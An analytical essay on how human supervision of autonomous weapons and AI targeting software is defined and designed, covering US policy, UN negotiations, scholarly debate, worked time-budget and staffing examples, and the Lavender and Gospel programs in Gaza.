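The oldest American requirement concerns strategic missile defence. In 1987 Congress barred funding for certain systems that could open fire without "an affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Armed forces called this type of requirement "positive human control". The statute at least requires a decision before firing, but it does not specify what the person must know when deciding. Hawley's complaint that officials would accept a warm body at the console is about that omission.

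The Pentagon's *Directive 3000.09* has used a broader formula since its first version in 2012, and the 2023 revision kept it. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this is a design requirement, a weapon meets it if people are able to exercise judgement, and the wording does not specify who will do so, about what, or when. In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the US government explained that it had chosen the word "appropriate" for its flexibility, since the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

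The directive does add firmer requirements to this formula. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding, and they must be persuaded that the level of judgement is appropriate. This may be a serious hurdle, but it still leaves the standard to be settled case by case, largely out of public view.

The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. That deadline passed around September 2026, apparently without a public replacement, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the department requires.

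In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of American targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack, but did not announce it. The document is unclassified but unpublished, so most of what outsiders know comes from a Bloomberg article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

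Moving from initiating actions to monitoring them changes the supervisor's job as well as the technology. The supervisor no longer has to form a reason to act but instead needs a reason to interrupt, which is the harder position according to Bainbridge.

The document warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking. The document also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but, according to Bloomberg, provides none. Commanders stay responsible for what their forces strike, whatever tool they use. These cautions are reasonable, but none specifies what the monitor should look for.

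When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the doctrine, which concerns future systems, while the reply concerns present ones. But the reply's meaning depends heavily on which decisions count as critical. The question had some urgency because weeks before the revision, the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

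### What governments agreed at the UN

Diplomats have spent more than a decade on the same problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Campaigners there want a standard of *meaningful human control*, under which people must have real, informed influence over the use of force. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the term to Article 36, a campaign group that introduced it in 2013. Governments have never agreed on what the standard requires or whether to adopt it.

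The group of government experts that led the talks instead used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), listed measures that states should take to ensure this. A human should assess the legal obligations. The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting its targets, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it makes. The system should be unable to significantly change its mission without human intervention. Someone should be able to deactivate it in time, "and/or" it should contain a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

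Most of these measures take effect before launch. The last comes closest to describing a job for someone watching the weapon in flight, but the "and/or" apparently lets a state satisfy it with a timer instead. Elsewhere in the draft, states were to train operators, give them understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". So the drafters recognised that the operator might be unreliable, but left each state to find out how unreliable.

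The July 2024 draft definition of an autonomous weapon also covered systems needing "only nominal human input after activation", which would include those with a token supervisor. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this wording as a guard against loopholes. The wording was gone by December 2025, so a government could argue that a weapon needing one hurried click per target wasn't autonomous, even if the person clicking had no influence. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, narrowed this gap slightly in September 2026. According to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, he said for the record that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. A weapon with an automatic mode would therefore count even while its crew kept it in a manual one. A weapon that cannot fire without the click would probably still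 fall outside the definition.

By the final session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the argument had moved to word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Another machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows why the order mattered to delegates. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase encouraged people to think a human had to control the system continuously. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of how armed forces control what they do, and that the judgment is what must stay human. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, recommended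 putting "human" before both nouns.

Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". In air defence, the delegate said, threats arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh worried instead that wording which allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly" would let their involvement become remote or procedural.

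The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took an intermediate position. Its delegate said the law requires users to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, so they must be able to anticipate and limit them, but doesn't necessarily require direct human control of the weapon itself. Because users need to control these effects, the ICRC wanted every measure in the draft to be compulsory, while Canada's delegate denied that the measures were cumulative obligations.

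The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch later summarised it to a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said the report included a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to implement it. Austria's delegate complained at the meeting that a few governments had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Russia's delegate said human control was important and each state should choose its forms and methods. Hours before the adoption, Turkey had stated for the record that it understood the report's wording on control and human judgement to set no new legal standard and require no constant direct control.

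The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed starting treaty negotiations. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relied on Reuters. Designers will therefore have no international definition of the supervisor's job before 2028, and they may not have one then either.

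### Is a small role good enough?

Bode and Watts think armed forces have been defining the supervisor's job all along through the systems they build. They catalogued 28 air defence systems with automated features and studied in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In their view, human control had become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators couldn't deliberate, given the speed and complexity of the task, and each new generation of automation had reduced what people meant by control. This left operators with a "minimal but impossibly complex" role.

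Giving an air defence operator a few seconds and a veto has been called an emerging norm, an unspoken understanding of what is appropriate. This arrangement can become the standard for later weapons without anyone deciding that it is enough, because engineers copy the previous system and governments regard air defence as the harmless case. Singapore's intervention in September 2026 looks like an example, since the delegate used the pace of air defence as a reason against stronger wording for autonomous weapons in general.

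Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to loitering munitions and decision-support software. Her account of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, shows how loosely the term "human control" can be used. The manufacturer advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". After UN investigators reported in 2021 that Libyan government-affiliated forces had used the drone to attack without supervision, the company said that an operator performs its missions in full.

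This evidence has limits. Bode and Watts chose their four systems because those systems had failed, so the cases show how a minimal role can go wrong but not how often supervisors succeed. Bode cites Hawley for the claim that operators have become passive supervisors, so the two accounts aren't independent on that point. Norms are also hard to distinguish from constraints, since states might accept a small role for the operator because other states do or because fast missiles leave no alternative.

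Bode and Watts want a treaty to set three conditions for the operator: a working understanding of how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, enough knowledge of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of trusting it. The operator must also be able to abort the attack. They consider a weapon that can't meet these conditions unacceptable. They see control at the moment of use as decisive, and think controls in design and testing are insufficient by themselves.

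Hawley agrees with much of this account of the problem but is less hopeful about the solution. He suspects it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. If so, a treaty could require understanding and scrutiny that few crews would ever achieve. Bode and Watts partly concede this, calling rigorous training necessary but not enough to solve the problem. When the conditions can't be met, they would rule the weapon out, while Hawley would still run Patriot almost automatically against a mass missile attack.

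Horowitz and the Pentagon defend the flexible standard, and their best argument is about existing weapons. A radar-homing missile has no supervisor after launch, and armed forces have used such missiles for decades. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Paul Scharre, another former Pentagon official, warned against holding future weapons to a standard that accepted weapons have never met. They thought people could exercise control by making an informed decision to use a weapon, provided it was well tested and its users well trained. A rule requiring someone to watch every weapon in flight would prohibit some fairly ordinary missiles but still allow an operator to approve a target carelessly.

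Their second argument is about speed. A standard that forbade automatic fire when a dozen missiles are closing on a ship would protect nobody. Russia and the United States also oppose new binding instruments because they regard existing law as sufficient, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. If the law already requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, a detailed rule about operators could restrict those forces without adding protection.

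These reasons justify a flexible policy, since one formula has to cover a ship's gun, a radar-homing missile and a drone that searches for tanks, but they don't justify leaving the formula undefined for any one weapon. An official who must show "appropriate" judgement can point to almost any decision by almost anyone, and the history of "positive human control" suggests that some will. Singapore's objection is correct about an operator with five seconds to decide, but it doesn't apply to the commander who decided that morning where to place the battery and which mode to run it in. Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for both the operator and the commander.

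### Purposes besides catching errors

Another problem with compensation framing is that it treats every supervisor as a quality inspector, when governments and campaigners often want the person there for some other reason. Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of those affected, carrying responsibility and slowing things down. In weapons systems, these purposes lead to different jobs, sometimes for different people.

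Governments most often say the supervisor is there to exercise legal judgement. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated, so whoever makes that judgement needs an estimate of both. An operator at a console may know how many people are in a building, but seldom knows how much destroying it would help the campaign. The judgement belongs with a commander and a legal adviser during planning, when a veto button is nearly useless. They need time, an estimate of civilian harm and the freedom to decide against the strike.

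A supervisor who is there to be accountable must have real influence. Panama's delegate told the September session that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) made the stronger claim that meaningful accountability is possible only if there is meaningful control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the alternative a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. An accountable supervisor needs authority to match the responsibility, and a record of what was on the screen and what he or she decided. The accountable supervisor could be a commander who never examines individual nominations but chooses how many the staff must process each day.

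Restraint means declining to attack when the attack would be lawful and the machine has made no mistake. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, describes a case from Afghanistan in *Army of None* (2018). A girl of about five or six walked around his sniper team's position with goats, apparently reporting its location to Taliban fighters. He believes the law would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody on the team considered it. A supervisor meant to exercise restraint needs to see who the target is and be able to refuse the attack without giving a technical reason. Scoring analysts on agreement with the software removes this purpose, perhaps without the unit noticing.

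Of the purposes a supervisor might serve, protecting dignity has the least to do with accuracy. On this view, a person should be killed only if another person has made a decision about them, so even a machine that never made a mistake would wrong the people it killed. The supervisor therefore has to consider each target individually, and approving a category such as "armed men in this area" isn't enough. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people altogether, mainly on legal grounds, because it doubts that such weapons could reliably spare the wounded or those who surrender. A prohibition would also satisfy the argument from dignity, since no supervisor could be asked to make a decision about a person's death in seconds. Sceptics reply that artillery crews have never considered their victims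 individually, and that it is unclear how an officer's brief look at a screen benefits the people killed. This is a good objection to making dignity a rule for all weapons, but a weaker defence of a military that advertises individual human review and then allows 20 seconds for it.

Delay is the purpose that requires the least from the supervisor, who needs little expertise and mainly has to be protected from pressure to hurry. Extra time lets new information arrive, as it probably would have for the Tornado. A mandatory pause in the software could provide that time more reliably. Against a ballistic missile, though, delay only reduces the time left to intercept it.

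Giving one person all of these purposes creates conflicts. Respecting dignity requires the supervisor to spend time on every target, but catching errors may require skipping the obvious ones to concentrate on the doubtful ones. A supervisor who knows that investigators will look for someone to blame may refuse good target nominations, or may approve whatever the software recommends because agreement is easier to defend. A designer therefore has to choose the supervisor's purpose before deciding who should fill the role.

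### Writing the role down

When the purpose is catching errors, a designer can write the job in a few sentences. A usable *role statement* specifies which error the supervisor is looking for, what evidence would reveal it, by when the supervisor must find it, and what action stops the attack. Here is a poor one, of a kind that would fit comfortably in a policy document:

> A qualified operator remains in the loop and exercises appropriate judgement over every engagement, taking account of context that the system may miss.

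This sentence is an example of compensation framing. It doesn't specify which context matters, so the operator can't know what to look at and the engineers can't know what to display. It also sets no deadline and names no action. If a strike goes well, the operator is judged to have exercised appropriate judgement, and if it kills the wrong people, the operator is judged to have failed to, so no result could show that the role itself was badly designed.

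Compare a statement for an analyst who checks buildings nominated by a targeting program. The numbers are invented for illustration:

> The duty imagery analyst checks each nominated building for one error: the program lists it as military, but civilians now use it. The analyst has 20 minutes to examine an image less than 48 hours old and the current register of schools, clinics and shelters, neither of which the program used, before the nomination goes to the commander. If the analyst finds signs of civilian use, or has no recent image, they press Hold, which keeps the building off the strike list until the commander records a reason for restoring it.

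The statement avoids Bainbridge's impossible task because the analyst looks at outside evidence that the program never had, instead of redoing the program's reasoning. It also stops the strike when the image is missing. Under the poor statement, an analyst with nothing to look at would probably approve the strike, since nothing would seem wrong.

The deadline for a decision can show that a supervisor's role is impossible before anyone builds it. Suppose a battery's crew must decide about an aircraft while it is between 60 and 20 kilometres away. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft covers those 40 kilometres in 160 seconds. If the crew needs 20 seconds to read the track and 90 to ask headquarters whether a friendly flight is due, it can finish the check with 50 seconds to spare. A missile at 1,500 metres per second covers the same distance in under 27 seconds. The check would still take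 110 seconds, so training and diligence cannot make that crew a safeguard against firing on a friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile.

A narrow statement of the supervisor's task leaves out unanticipated problems, which people are supposed to be good at noticing. An analyst told to look for civilian use might overlook wrong coordinates. A designer can reduce this risk by letting the analyst press Hold for any reason, but shouldn't count that permission as protection against any particular error, because nobody has established that the analyst would have the evidence to see it. Checking the coordinates needs its own statement, and possibly a second person to compare them with a map.

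A designer may understand a possible error well, such as the system mistaking a friendly jet for a missile, and still find no evidence that would reach the crew in time to catch it. Writing "the operator will use judgement" doesn't give the operator a job that a person can do. The designer can instead supply the missing evidence, move the decision to someone who has more time, or keep the weapon out of places where the error is likely.

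## Choosing which decisions people make, and when

If evidence of an error can't reach the crew in time, someone has to deal with the error earlier. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes a life-cycle view of control, in which developers, commanders and operators all make judgements that shape what a weapon later does.

A hypothetical example shows what people can decide at each stage. An army buys a loitering munition that searches for tanks, and a battalion later sends it into a farming valley where enemy armour may be hiding.

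During design, developers choose the images the classifier learns from and whether anyone can call off an attack. If they leave out an abort function, commanders won't have one once the army has accepted the design. The wording developers choose for the operator's screen also matters. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests that operators may react differently to "95 per cent enemy" than to a one-in-twenty chance that the target is something else.

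If testers find that a munition mistakes one combine harvester in 20 for a tank, the army can retrain it, ban its use on farmland at harvest time, or reject it. Once units are using the weapon, they depend on tests that covered only the conditions the testers happened to try.

During mission planning, the commander decides whether to use the munition in this valley and, if so, within what limits. Planners can study recent photographs and ask whether farmers are in the fields, but their information starts to go out of date as soon as they finish.

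Activation is the operator's last chance to check the plan against current conditions and cancel without losing anything. After launch, the operator can change only what the radio link allows. While the link works, the operator can redirect the munition or abort its attack until the final seconds.

A review after a strike can't help the people who were in the strike area, but it can stop the next munition from being launched. Its value depends partly on how the weapon was designed, because investigators have little to examine besides the crater if the weapon sends back no images.

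### Legal reviews and software that keeps changing

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes this legal review from two other American processes. In one, senior officials check autonomous weapons against Pentagon policy, and in the other, testers establish what a weapon can do.

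A weapon can pass legal review and still be unlawful to use in some places. Lawyers could approve the tank-hunting munition, perhaps with conditions, because it might be lawful in an empty desert. Someone in the battalion must still decide whether the valley is enough like an empty desert for the munition to be used lawfully there.

Machine learning makes reviews harder to time. Units have good reason to retrain a classifier on fresh images from the war they are fighting. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing the new version can take longer than producing the next one, and that a small change in the training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Nobody may know whether retraining a classifier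 has had a significant impact until they have tested it.

Wood and Hamilton want armed forces to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. An adviser could notice a missing abort function while it is still easy to add. But the company would decide when to ask for advice, and the scheme is designed to add no oversight. The armed forces would therefore still need an independent test of each version they field. A commander can also refuse an untested update and keep using the old version, whose faults are already known.

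In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that the policy update ordered by the White House could shorten testing to get weapons into the field faster.

### Limits on area, time and target

Planners can't know what a searching munition will encounter, but they can reduce how much it encounters by limiting the area and duration of its search. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one harvester an hour crosses each ten square kilometres of the valley, and the munition attacks one in 20 of those it sees. If it searches 20 square kilometres for two hours, it will see about four harvesters, an average of one wrong attack for every five flights. If the commander limits the search to five square kilometres and half an hour, the average falls to one for every 80 flights, a 16-fold reduction with the same classifier.

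A short time limit also keeps the planners' information current. If they photographed the valley at two o'clock and the munition stops searching at three, they only have to judge what could change in an hour. Limiting the number of attacks protects against repeated errors. If the munition mistakes harvesters for tanks, a limit of one attack means a person looks at the result before the munition attacks again.

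Limits on target type work best for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or warships, and badly for pickup trucks. They don't restrict location, so a limit that allows attacks on radars would also allow an attack on a radar on a school roof. The GGE's draft limited both target type and location, restricting autonomous weapons to military objects inside a defined perimeter. According to Gallego's letter, the American directive already ensures that such weapons are geographically limited and that people can terminate their use.

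These limits let some targets escape, such as a tank that drives out of the search area. Wide limits make more sense at sea or in the desert, where civilians are unlikely to be nearby, and tight ones make more sense near farms and towns. Geographic limits also rely on navigation. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the munition may be unable to detect that it has strayed, though a timer would still work.

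### Weapons control statuses and modes

Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* defines three weapons control statuses that air-defence commanders use to limit when crews may fire. Under *weapons hold*, crews may fire only when under attack or on a formal order. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at anything they haven't positively identified as friendly. If an aircraft doesn't answer queries or match a known flight, crews may therefore fire at it under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

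A hold status suits a tense border where no war has started, or a period when many friendly jets are returning. Tight suits airspace shared by friendly, enemy and civilian aircraft. Free makes sense when commanders are confident that no friendly or civilian aircraft are flying, or in a raid so heavy that waiting to identify each track would lead to more deaths than the occasional mistake. A commander can change the status by the hour, and set one for aircraft and another for missiles.

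All three statuses allow a crew to fire in self-defence. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, this right is inherent in all weapon control procedures, although it may not extend to defending others. A computer's mistake can therefore lead a crew to fire under any status. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defence, so weapons hold would probably not have saved the aircraft.

The status governs what the crew may shoot, and the mode governs what the computer does without them. If a battery is under weapons tight but in automatic mode, the programmers have in effect decided what counts as "confirmed as hostile." Selectable modes are useful when the threat changes during a day, because the crew can consider each shot in the morning and hand a missile raid to the computer in the afternoon. But the crew can also forget which mode they are in, as the tactical director near Karbala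 may have done in 2003. One remedy would be an automatic mode that lapses after ten minutes unless the commander renews it, with a warning first because a lapse during a raid could be disastrous.

### What silence should mean

Consent and veto differ only when the supervisor doesn't answer, so the choice between them depends on which tracks go unanswered. Suppose a missile that gets through kills four people on average, and a mistaken shot at a friendly jet kills two. During a raid, eight in ten tracks that the computer labels hostile are hostile. If the supervisor fails to respond to ten of them, a system that needs consent holds fire and eight missiles get through, killing 32 people, while a system subject to veto fires on all ten and shoots down two friendly jets, killing four.

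On a quiet day, perhaps only one label in ten is correct. The same ten unanswered tracks would then result in four deaths under consent and 18 under veto. With these invented figures, veto is better whenever more than a third of the labels are correct. A more attentive crew makes the choice matter less but doesn't change which default is better.

The default should therefore change with the traffic, and a battery may need to stop using veto by evening even if veto was right at noon. This reasoning is limited because commanders can only estimate how many labels are correct, and because counting deaths can't make it lawful to attack someone whom nobody has identified as a target.

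Offensive strikes favour consent much more strongly. Trabucco imagines an armed drone that detects a vehicle carrying enemy forces and predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone asks its operators to authorise a strike, but fires with a second to spare while one of them is still deliberating, killing six noncombatants. She uses the story to argue that looking only at the operator ignores the drone's designers and the planner who allowed it to strike in that area. One of their earlier choices was to treat silence as permission, even though the drone's message looked like a request for consent. If the drone had held fire, the vehicle would have driven on and the operators might have found it again later, a second chance that defensive systems rarely get after failing to fire.

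Someone must also decide in advance what the weapon does when communications fail, since the supervisor can then no longer intervene. If it stops, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link, but if it continues, the same jamming removes the human check. One compromise is to let the weapon finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen but not start a new attack. The Pentagon's 2012 directive adopted this rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft, and Ukrainian drones that complete a pilot's attack after losing the signal work similarly. The compromise is reasonable when the target is a tank in a field, but less so when it is a car that may enter a crowded street before the drone hits it.

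An isolated air-defence battery is different because its crew is still present but has less information. Switching to a stricter weapons control status would protect friendly aircraft but leave the battery more exposed to attack.

### A time budget

How much a supervisor can contribute during an engagement depends partly on how much time the other steps leave. In a hypothetical case, a radar detects a threat 30 kilometres away, flying straight at the battery at 300 metres per second, so it will arrive in 100 seconds. The computer takes 15 seconds to classify it. The interceptor takes 25 seconds to reach it, so it must launch within 75 seconds of detection. The supervisor needs 30 seconds to grasp the situation, including what else is flying nearby and which mode the battery is in. That leaves 30 seconds for judgement.

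For any other threat, the time left is the distance divided by the speed, minus 70 seconds:

| Speed | Detected at | Time to arrival | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 30 km | 100 s | 30 s |
| 300 m/s | 24 km | 80 s | 10 s |
| 300 m/s | 21 km | 70 s | none |
| 333 m/s | 30 km | 90 s | 20 s |
| 400 m/s | 30 km | 75 s | 5 s |
| 600 m/s | 30 km | 50 s | 20 s too few |
| 600 m/s | 60 km | 100 s | 30 s |
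| 1,500 m/s | 30 km | 20 s | 50 s too few |

A veto stops being a real check well before the last column reaches zero. Suppose a radio call to ask about friendly flights takes 20 seconds. A supervisor with less time than that can consult only the screen, which shows the classification they are supposed to be checking. At 30 kilometres, this happens once the threat flies faster than 333 metres per second, only 11% faster than in the first row.

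The computer needs 40 seconds if nobody checks its work, so it can stop a threat 30 kilometres away at speeds of up to 750 metres per second. If a supervisor needs another 30 seconds to understand the situation, that limit drops to about 430. Between those speeds, a battery can defend itself only if it fires without waiting for an informed decision. At lower speeds a person has at least some time to decide, and at higher speeds the interceptor would be too late even if nobody were consulted. The argument that a threat is too fast for a human therefore supports automatic fire only within this range, which a designer can calculate for each weapon.

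The budget also shows where to find more time. A second radar 30 kilometres further forward would add 100 seconds in the original case. A supervisor who has been following the traffic might need 10 seconds instead of 30 to understand a new track. If the crew can destroy an interceptor in flight, they can change their minds for up to 25 seconds after launch and lose only the interceptor.

On the other hand, the example gives the crew extra time by assuming that they can intercept the threat directly above the battery. If they must hit it at least six kilometres out, they lose 20 seconds and have ten left for judgement.

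### When close supervision does harm

Suppose 12 missiles appear at once, all 30 kilometres away and approaching at 300 metres per second. The battery must launch its interceptors within 75 seconds of detection. The computer and the supervisor together use 45 of those seconds before the first decision, which leaves 30. If the supervisor must consent to each launch and takes ten seconds over each, the battery fires at three missiles and the other nine get through. Taking five seconds each would let the battery fire at three more, but would leave the supervisor little time to check each launch.

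Here, the people the battery was defending die because the supervisor must consent to each engagement separately. Extra supervisors might help, though dividing a raid among several people creates other problems. A better remedy is to have the supervisor consent once to engaging the whole raid. If that decision takes ten seconds, there is time to launch against every missile, and a person has still judged whether this is a raid and whether friendly aircraft are nearby.

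Commanders can also authorise automatic fire in advance, so that the computer responds to a saturation attack without waiting for human approval. They can limit this permission to one direction, a short period, and tracks whose speed and path no friendly aircraft could match. The last limit matters most because overly broad criteria can match friendly aircraft, as happened with Patriot in 2003.

During a saturation attack, an enemy can mix cheap decoys with real missiles, and a computer that automatically fires at everything may empty the launchers before the second wave. Someone should therefore watch the stock of interceptors and be able to stop the computer from firing them at decoys. That person doesn't need to decide on each shot.

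Heavy raids are also rare, and a mode suited to them can become routine, as happened with Patriot. If a rule permits automatic fire because many missiles are incoming, it should end that permission when the number drops.

### How much can planners decide in advance?

Some writers conclude that people should exercise judgement mainly before the engagement. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues for this in another Modern War Institute article. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one but know little else. They would have to rely on cues such as how it moves, when it appears and what is normal locally.

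Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone. He responds similarly to the objection that combat is too novel for any model. If a model trained on extensive data can't handle a situation, he argues, a tired operator probably can't either.

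In his view, the underlying question is how many missed threats to accept to avoid killing innocent people. He thinks leaders should settle this through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that the answer doesn't depend on who is on shift. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing individual shots.

Ordinary air strikes already work partly like this. A pilot who bombs a military compound on an overcast night may never see it. Other people have chosen the coordinates and the bomb and estimated the harm to civilians, and the pilot mainly flies to the right place and releases the weapon. But those planners studied one particular compound. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Planners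 must then judge a type of target in places they can only partly imagine.

This gap weakens Santoro's dilemma. A sergeant who learned that morning that the local bakery delivers in white vans is relying on a fact rather than intuition, and nobody could have included that fact in the model months earlier. Santoro partly allows for this, because he argues against overrides by an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". His argument, like Bainbridge's, is much weaker when the supervisor has a separate source of information.

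In his answer about novelty, he also assumes that the operator has to decide, but an operator who is baffled by a scene can often wait. Engineers can program a model to hold fire when a scene is unfamiliar, but this works only if the model detects that it is unfamiliar, and classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong labels for things that were not in their training data.

Santoro's argument is stronger on the trade-off between missed threats and wrongful deaths, because a lieutenant shouldn't have to set national policy on civilian risk in ten seconds. Leaders can decide in advance how much expected harm would rule out a strike. But applying that limit still requires someone with a current view of the scene, who can see, for example, that four children have just climbed into the van.

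Watching for systemic failure protects people much less in a short campaign than in a long one. Suppose a system expected to hit the wrong target in 5% of attacks starts doing so in 15%, and the monitor raises the alarm if two attacks in ten hit the wrong target. In ten attacks, the monitor would miss the change more than half the time, even if every mistake came to light immediately, which is unlikely in a war. Even when the monitor did notice, people would already have been killed by mistake.

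Just Security takes a more cautious upstream view, arguing that commanders who set limits can achieve more than an operator who intervenes at the last minute, but that no testing regime can predict every outcome and operators are still needed to guide the weapon, observe it and terminate an attack. The GGE's draft could help determine which decisions can be made early, since it would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Planners can usually meet that standard for a warship far from shore, because the target will still be a warship an hour later, but they may know too little about a white van in a town to meet it even ten minutes ahead.

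Moving judgement to earlier stages also moves responsibility. Santoro thinks armed forces can extend their existing distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to engineers and procurement officers. This would work for an engineer who hid a known fault. It is less clear what it would achieve if designers, testers and planners each made a defensible choice but together sent a munition into a valley full of harvesters.

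## Matching the number of decisions to the people who check them

A battery facing 12 missiles runs out of time because the missiles keep getting closer. A headquarters that uses software to nominate targets usually has no such deadline, and an analyst could spend a whole day on one building. But the software keeps nominating more buildings in the meantime, so an analyst who wants to keep up has to spend less time on each.

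When this happens, the analyst still opens each nomination and presses Approve, so the unit can truthfully say that a person approved every strike. But an analyst short of time will probably stop telephoning other units, then stop reading the intelligence behind the nomination, and eventually check only what takes a glance. If the software is right nine times in ten, these shortcuts will seem harmless, because someone who approves everything is also right nine times in ten.

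### How many reviewers a list needs

A short formula gives the number of people a unit needs:

> reviewers needed at once = nominations per hour × hours per review ÷ share of time a reviewer can be busy

In a hypothetical example, a program nominates 1,000 targets a day, or about 42 an hour. If each review takes ten minutes, an hour's nominations take about seven hours to review. If reviewers can spend 70% of their shift reviewing, about ten must be on duty at a time to keep up, or 30 over three eight-hour shifts. Having two people review each nomination separately would double that to about 60. These figures assume no days off, and a five-day week would raise the 30 to 42.

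At 20 seconds per nomination, one person working without a break can review the same list in 5.6 hours. The work therefore takes one person or 60, depending on what counts as a review. Either staffing level satisfies a rule that a human must approve each target.

Reviewers can't be busy all the time, partly because they need breaks and partly because nominations arrive unevenly. If a lone reviewer's work arrives at random and varies in length, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait as the average review time multiplied by the share of time the reviewer is busy and divided by the share they are idle. With reviews that average ten minutes, a nomination waits 23 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 70% of the time, 90 minutes at 90%, and more than three hours at 95%. Waits are much shorter with a pool of ten people, because whoever is free takes the next nomination,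 but the pool's queue also grows quickly as idle time disappears, and a long queue gives reviewers a reason to hurry.

The same formula gives the time available for each review when the number of reviewers is fixed. If ten people are on duty and the program starts nominating 2,000 targets a day, each review has to shrink to five minutes. An engineer who doubles the software's output can halve the length of a review without anyone deciding to shorten it.

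### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is the best-known case of targets being nominated faster than people could check them, although accounts of it conflict.

Israel's process for approving targets used to be slow. According to Dwoskin's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (The Washington Post, 2024), analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it joined the list. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Israel's signals intelligence unit in 2021, saw people as a bottleneck in this process and promoted software to speed it up. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a former chief of staff says that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that with the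 new system it produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings, tunnels and other objects as targets. According to the Post's sources, Lavender scored people by how likely they were to belong to a militant group, and a score could rise because someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address and phone number. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in 2021. The total includes targets that neither program suggested.

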